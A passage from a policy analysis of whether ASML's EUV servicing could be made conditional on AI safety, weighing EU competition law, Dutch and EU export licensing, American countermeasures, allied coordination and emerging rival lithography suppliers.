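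Competition law is a more general obstacle. Article 102 of the EU's main treaty forbids a company to abuse a dominant position, and ASML is dominant as the only seller of EUV scanners. The article lists several examples of abuse, including making a contract depend on obligations unrelated to its subject. A demand that TSMC drop certain AI customers before ASML repairs a scanner could fit that example. In the *United Brands* case of 1978, the EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant firm may not stop supplying a long-standing customer who places ordinary orders and follows normal commercial practice.

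ASML could answer that it was protecting the public. Hilti, which makes nail guns, tried a similar defence when it restricted supplies to customers who used other firms' nails, which it called unsafe. In 1991 an EU court rejected this defence, ruling that a dominant company should not act on its own initiative against products it considers dangerous when public authorities exist to do so. The EU has an AI law and regulators to enforce it, so a court could easily reject ASML's defence for the same reason.

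The outcome isn't certain. ASML does not compete with its customers, whereas the dominant firm did in many of the refusal-to-supply cases. A judge would also have to find that cutting off a fab in Taiwan had substantial effects inside the EU, and a resulting shortage of processors would probably be enough. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide sales, or about €3.3 billion on ASML's 2025 figures. A government order would remove most of this risk, because EU courts do not hold a company responsible for conduct that the law requires of it.

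ASML also depends on the firms it would discipline. *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026) reports that TSMC is its largest customer and that less than 1% of ASML's 2025 revenue came from Europe. HotNews' *Mutarea pregătită de SUA privind cea mai valoroasă companie din Europa* reports that ASML warned in October that its planned output would not satisfy customers in 2027 or 2028. That demand gives ASML some protection for now, because it could sell any machine it refused one buyer to someone else. But the remaining buyers would see that ASML was willing to judge their customers, and the chipmakers that helped pay for EUV in 2012 could pay for a rival.

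Nothing ASML has said suggests that it wants this role. When the broadcaster RTL asked about the "stop button", the company called for continuing dialogue between governments, industry and research institutes, according to Omroep Brabant. *ASML boss calls for European pushback against US* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has called the American export bans "economically motivated" and warned against disturbing the chip supply chain. He was talking about China, but a company that resents governments choosing its customers is unlikely to start choosing them on political grounds.

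ASML's shareholders would object too. Its shares closed 6.1% lower on the Monday after Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, merely called for slower AI development in September, according to ANP's *Chipbedrijven noteren flink lager, AEX sluit met klein verlies*. At the market value HotNews gave in December, about $513 billion, a fall of that size would be about $31 billion.

### What Dutch export licences reach

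The Dutch government already has something close to a conditional licensing scheme. A minister grants export licences for chipmaking equipment under the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), an order published in the official gazette. The applicant must name the final user, and customs officials can ask for the sales contract and a statement of end use. The minister can attach conditions, mainly to make sure the goods reach the stated user and serve the stated purpose, and can withdraw the licence if the exporter breaks them or if foreign and security policy requires it.

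The requirement applies to every destination outside the EU (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024). In 2023 officials expected 24 applications at first and about 20 a year afterwards, so checking each one against an additional condition would not take many people.

This national order covers only part of ASML's range. EUV scanners are on the common EU list, which all member states must enforce, and the better immersion models joined them in November 2025. The older immersion models stayed on the Dutch list. That month's Dutch revision, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025), also covers equipment that raises the output of a controlled immersion scanner by 1% or more. The Dutch government can therefore refuse some of the paid upgrades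 that ASML's servicing business relies on, at least for immersion machines.

For EUV, the reach of a Dutch refusal depends on where the fab stands.

| Where the EUV fabs are | What ASML needs to send a listed machine or part |
|---|---|
| Taiwan | A licence, often a "global" one that covers many shipments |
| South Korea | A licence; the EU's general permission for the country covers only certain items |
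| United States, Japan | Probably only a notification, under an EU-wide general permission |
| Israel | A licence |
| Ireland | Nothing, since goods moving inside the EU are not exports |

The third row comes from the *Union General Export Authorisation guidance* of Ireland's Department of Enterprise, which describes a standing permission to send most listed items to a few close partners, including the United States and Japan. A company declares that it is using the permission instead of applying for a licence for each shipment. The exceptions seem to concern mainly nuclear, missile and similar goods. If so, the Dutch government could use an ordinary licensing decision to hold up a scanner bound for TSMC in Taiwan, but not a scanner bound for Intel in Arizona. Samsung and TSMC would complain, with good reason, that a rule meant for everyone mostly burdened Asian fabs.

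Licences are an even weaker way to stop repairs. General notes in the EU list exempt the minimum technology and software that a customer needs to install, run, maintain or repair a machine whose export a government has authorised, and the Dutch list adopts the same notes. EU rules generally require permission for technical help only when the authorities warn that the goods may be used for weapons of mass destruction or certain military purposes. An engineer who lives in Hsinchu, works for ASML's Taiwanese subsidiary and fits a part from a Taiwanese warehouse exports nothing from the Netherlands.

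Spare mirrors and stage modules need a licence to leave the EU. But ASML develops and builds its EUV light source in San Diego, so a replacement droplet generator, the part a fab would run out of first, may well travel from California to Taiwan without passing through the Netherlands. If it does, it is under American export control.

The Dutch parliament could close these gaps with a new law binding ASML and its subsidiaries everywhere, but that would be the same kind of extraterritorial rule that the Dutch government condemns in the MATCH Act. TSMC and its government could also respond in Europe, where TSMC is building a fab in Dresden with Bosch, Infineon and the Dutch chipmaker NXP.

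### Whether AI safety is a lawful ground for refusal

EU law lets a member state restrict exports of machines that are not on the common list for reasons of human rights or public security, including the prevention of terrorism. Officials can consider a broader set of factors for listed goods. The recitals reproduced in EU Monitor's *Regulation 2021/821* (2021) mention international commitments, national foreign and security policy, human rights, the intended end use and the risk of diversion, but not AI.

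A lawyer for the Dutch state could still argue that public security justifies such a condition. In two 1995 judgments about German export controls, *Werner* and *Leifer*, the Court of Justice accepted that public security includes a country's external security, and that a serious disturbance of international relations can threaten it. The explanation attached to the 2023 order relied mainly on advanced weapons, but it added that uncontrolled exports could have other significant long-term consequences for the security of the Netherlands and its allies. If AI systems that nobody could control were a real prospect, they would seem to count among those consequences.

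The harder test is proportionality, meaning that a measure must suit its aim and that no milder one would do. In the earlier example of a fab where a fifth of the wafers carry AI chips, refusing to supply a mirror would stop four ordinary wafers for each AI wafer, and a judge would ask why the state had not first regulated the AI companies. The state would also have to connect a particular shipment to the danger, and TSMC can truthfully state its end use as making chips for anyone who orders them lawfully. The case would be much easier after a treaty on AI, because the Netherlands would then be carrying out an international commitment, a kind of reason licensing officials already deal with.

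World Trade Organization rules also forbid most export restrictions, with an exception for essential security interests in a war or other international emergency. Taiwan and South Korea are members and could bring a case. The case would move slowly because the organisation has had no working appeals body since 2019.

Refusals are rare. EU countries authorised €77.6 billion of trade in controlled goods in 2024 and reported 487 denials worth €0.2 billion, about a quarter of one per cent of the authorised value, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The report notes that Taiwan receives significant volumes under global licences. Withdrawing one of those licences would stop many deliveries at once, so the threat is powerful but the punishment would be hard to target precisely.

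### What the European Union could do

Member states issue export licences, and the Commission only updates the common list. Its updates mostly copy what international regimes have agreed, according to the European Union's *EU list of dual use items* (2025). But in a 2024 policy paper the Commission proposed also listing items that those regimes had failed to agree on because of delays, and its September 2025 update included much of what the Netherlands had been controlling alone. Listing a machine only means that its export needs a licence, so a Dutch official would still decide TSMC's application.

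To impose a servicing condition, the EU would have to either amend the regulation, which needs the approval of the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments, or adopt sanctions, which need unanimity. Its sanctions on Russia ban technical help as well as goods, so EU law can cover servicing. Governments agreed to those measures because Russia had invaded a neighbour. It is hard to imagine all 27 agreeing to treat Taiwan's largest company similarly over a danger that many of them doubt.

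EU member states have struggled to agree even on defending ASML. In 2023 some Dutch politicians wanted to use the new Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that lets the EU retaliate with tariffs and other measures when a foreign power puts economic pressure on a member. IO+'s *ASML, The Netherlands or the EU* reported that the Dutch parliament voted this down, and that the trade minister thought the law did not apply because the American restrictions were not aimed at the Netherlands. France insisted that exports were a national matter.

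The mood has since changed. On 2 December 2026 President Emmanuel Macron stood beside Rob Jetten in Paris and said that Europe must show solidarity when a member comes under economic pressure. *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*, a Global Times article relaying Western news agencies, reported that France's trade minister said all EU instruments remained available but Paris would not "react impulsively". Global Times is a Chinese state paper with an interest in reporting a transatlantic quarrel, but the remarks match what other outlets carried. These governments are uniting around ASML's freedom to sell, so a plan to restrict its sales further for the sake of AI safety would have to find different supporters.

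The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument might help the Dutch indirectly, though it gives nobody the power to impose an AI condition. If Washington punished the Netherlands for imposing one, the EU could declare this coercion and threaten countermeasures.

The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), a draft regulation published in June, does not seem to fill the gap. Its stated aims are to reduce dependence on foreign chips and prepare for shortages. It would subsidise equipment makers as part of the supply chain and let the Commission ask companies for information in a crisis. On export controls, it aims only to be consistent with the existing dual-use rules. The Commission does write of increasing the EU's "indispensability", which hints at leverage, but it wants to do this with money. The draft also shows why Europe would hesitate to stop foreign fabs. The EU makes less than 10% of the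 world's semiconductors and depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for chips below 5 nm. The Commission hopes for pilot production at a leading-edge plant of its own between 2030 and 2033.

### American power over ASML

The US government has several legal ways to regulate ASML. One is the foreign direct product rule, which the MATCH Act relies on. It can also claim authority over foreign goods that contain enough American parts, and it sets the threshold. Until October 2023 the usual threshold was 25% of a machine's value. The US then cut it to zero for certain DUV scanners bound for advanced Chinese fabs, four months after the Dutch government had set its own restrictions (van der Lugt, 2024, *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*).

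For EUV, Washington hardly needs either rule. The San Diego plant grew out of Cymer, an American firm that ASML bought in 2013, and is subject to American law. An order to stop shipping light sources would halt ASML's EUV production once its stock ran out, and fabs everywhere would lose access to any replacement parts the plant makes.

The US government is therefore best placed to limit servicing to compliant fabs. It could give orders to Applied Materials, Lam, KLA and ASML's American plant, and it could directly regulate Intel, Micron and TSMC's Arizona site. Chipmakers abroad would probably comply, as TSMC did when it stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. The main cost to the United States would come later, as foreign chipmakers replaced American suppliers wherever they could.

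In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models for users outside the United States. Europeans lost access for nearly three weeks, until the company negotiated an end to the restrictions. Casteels uses the episode to argue that Washington decides who gets frontier technology even when others depend on it. The comparison with ASML is imperfect, because Anthropic is an American company that can cut off users by changing its own servers.

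The Trump administration is unlikely to use these powers to slow AI. ANP reported that Trump dismissed Amodei's appeal in September as a "sick conspiracy". If the Dutch government or ASML acted alone, the US government would very likely be the main opponent, since the condition would disrupt the chip supply of Nvidia, Apple and the American AI companies.

Washington's reply could be severe. Paul Verhagen, a technology and geopolitics expert at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, told RTL that losing access to American banks or dollars would be "truly disastrous" for ASML, according to Omroep Brabant. The US Treasury can place a foreign company on a sanctions list, after which American banks must refuse its payments. Banks elsewhere usually refuse them too, because they need to clear dollars in New York. In 2025 Washington sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court in The Hague.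 One of them, Nicolas Guillou of France, described losing the use of payment cards and online services in Europe.

Full financial sanctions would also stop ASML from supporting Intel, Micron and TSMC in the United States, unless the Treasury wrote exceptions for them. Verhagen's scenario is therefore less likely than a narrower response, such as delayed permits for shipments from San Diego, tariffs on Dutch goods or penalties for particular executives. Washington might also apply pressure in a field unrelated to chips. Van der Lugt writes that Washington brought its support for Ukraine into the 2023 talks over DUV exports. The Netherlands is a small country that relies on American military protection, so it has more than its chip industry at stake in such talks.

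Some officials already distrust ASML. Omroep Brabant's *VS* reports that, in the dispute over whether an EUV machine had reached China, several told Bloomberg anonymously that they had evidence of the company's bad faith but did not provide it. If ASML or The Hague tried to dictate terms to American chipmakers, these officials would have a much better argument for taking control.

### A group of supplier states

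Governments have coordinated on chip equipment before. OSW's *The European front of the war over microchips* (2023) describes how the Dutch controls of September 2023 came out of talks with the United States and Japan. Each country wrote the restrictions into its own law. A larger group formed after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. By the European Commission's count, 39 governments, including the EU's 27, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, adopted similar export controls on Russia.

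That group includes every place with an EUV fab except Israel. A servicing condition agreed among its members would therefore apply mostly to fabs on their own territory, which their governments could regulate directly, with inspectors and fines, without involving ASML. Withdrawing service would be useful mainly as a penalty against a member that broke the agreement, because the other members could impose it without that government's help. Agreeing on the penalty in advance would make it more credible and remove the danger of American retaliation.

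Reaching such an agreement would be very hard. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the MATCH Act's attempt to align allied export rules politically ambitious and operationally ambiguous, and says the Netherlands and Japan have often acted discreetly to limit Chinese retaliation. *Why the Netherlands Must Hold the Line on ASML*, from the London defence institute RUSI, warns the Dutch that Beijing could retaliate if they accept American controls. An AI condition that applied to everyone could be easier for China to tolerate than the existing controls. But the countries that agreed to it would be limiting their own best fabs while SMIC continued to make AI chips on DUV scanners, so they would probably want China to sign too.

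### Does ASML give Europe a bargaining position?

Van der Lugt, a Dutch specialist on China, argues that lithography is Europe's main leverage for obtaining the semiconductor technology it lacks, and that other EU member states wasted it in 2023 by putting their car industries first. Ghori argues in *Why the Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* that American policy on China depends on Dutch export controls, so even a hint that the Dutch government might relax them would shift the balance of power overnight.

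Casteels thinks Europe cannot use ASML's monopoly. The company's customers are in Asia and the United States, and key parts come from America and remain subject to American law. He grants that Washington needs Dutch cooperation, a point he takes from Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of the Brussels think tank Bruegel. But the Netherlands would find it much harder to replace American markets and components than the United States would to do without Dutch consent. He also points out that any leverage belongs to the Dutch government, not to "Europe".

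These writers have different threats in mind, and Ghori's is to sell more to China. That threat is weaker than he suggests for EUV, because every scanner shipped from Veldhoven has a light source from San Diego, and Washington could refuse to let that part go to China. It is stronger for DUV machines and their servicing, where the American claim to jurisdiction rests on contested rules that the Dutch could challenge or decline to help enforce.

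Peter Wennink, ASML's former chief executive, describes a defensive use. According to ANP's *Oud-topman Wennink verwijt Europa nalatigheid bij beschermen ASML*, he said in a November podcast that Europe did not have to use ASML against anyone, but could have told Washington that the company was European and to leave it alone, since each side needs the other's technology. This seems the most realistic of the three positions. The United States has no other source of EUV scanners or of Zeiss's mirrors, a dependence Casteels underrates, and breaking ASML would damage Washington's own plans for chipmaking in Arizona and Texas.

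A servicing condition depends on a third kind of threat, which is to withhold support from fabs that make chips for American companies. Casteels is mostly right about this threat. Both sides can hurt each other, but the United States has many small penalties it can impose quickly, while the Dutch government's clearest legal power applies to exports to Taiwan and South Korea. Mutual dependence can protect an existing arrangement without making either side strong enough to impose a new one. Europe would have a better chance if it offered ASML's cooperation as part of an AI agreement that Washington already wanted.

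### How long the monopoly may last outside China

Whoever controls ASML has leverage only while chipmakers have no other supplier. ASML's Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, gave up on EUV, and neither is known to be preparing an EUV scanner for production. Since 2023 Canon has sold a nanoimprint machine, which presses a patterned stamp into the resist instead of projecting light. Canon claims it can print lines as narrow as 14 nm. Because the stamp touches the wafer, particles and wear cause defects. Aligning many layers is also difficult. The method suits memory chips, which tolerate some defects, better than processors.

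American start-ups are more ambitious. Substrate, based in San Francisco, raised $100 million in October 2025 to develop lithography with X-rays from a particle accelerator. It says it can print features comparable to those of ASML's high-NA machines and has aimed to make chips in its own American fabs by 2028. Printing test patterns is far from having a production tool, which would also need to match the speed, alignment and uptime of ASML's machines. Substrate can learn from ASML's long development of EUV, but chipmakers would still need years to qualify a new process, so a commercial alternative before the early 2030s seems unlikely.

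Another start-up, xLight, could reduce ASML's leverage sooner, though it does not plan to replace the scanner. It is developing a free-electron laser, which makes EUV light by steering a beam of fast electrons through magnets, and says that one laser could feed up to 20 ASML scanners. The design uses no tin, so it would eliminate the droplet generators and tin-coated collectors that now wear out fastest. The US Commerce Department agreed in December 2025 to support xLight with up to $150 million, and the company has aimed for a working prototype by 2028.

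A fab equipped this way would still need ASML's mirrors, stages and software, and its help to connect the new source. But it might run much longer after a cutoff, perhaps more like a DUV fab than today's EUV fabs. A government that used ASML's servicing to put pressure on American chip supply would also give Washington a strong reason to spend more on machines like this. New machines from a rival would at first do little for the owners of the several hundred EUV scanners already installed, who will need ASML's parts for as long as they run them.
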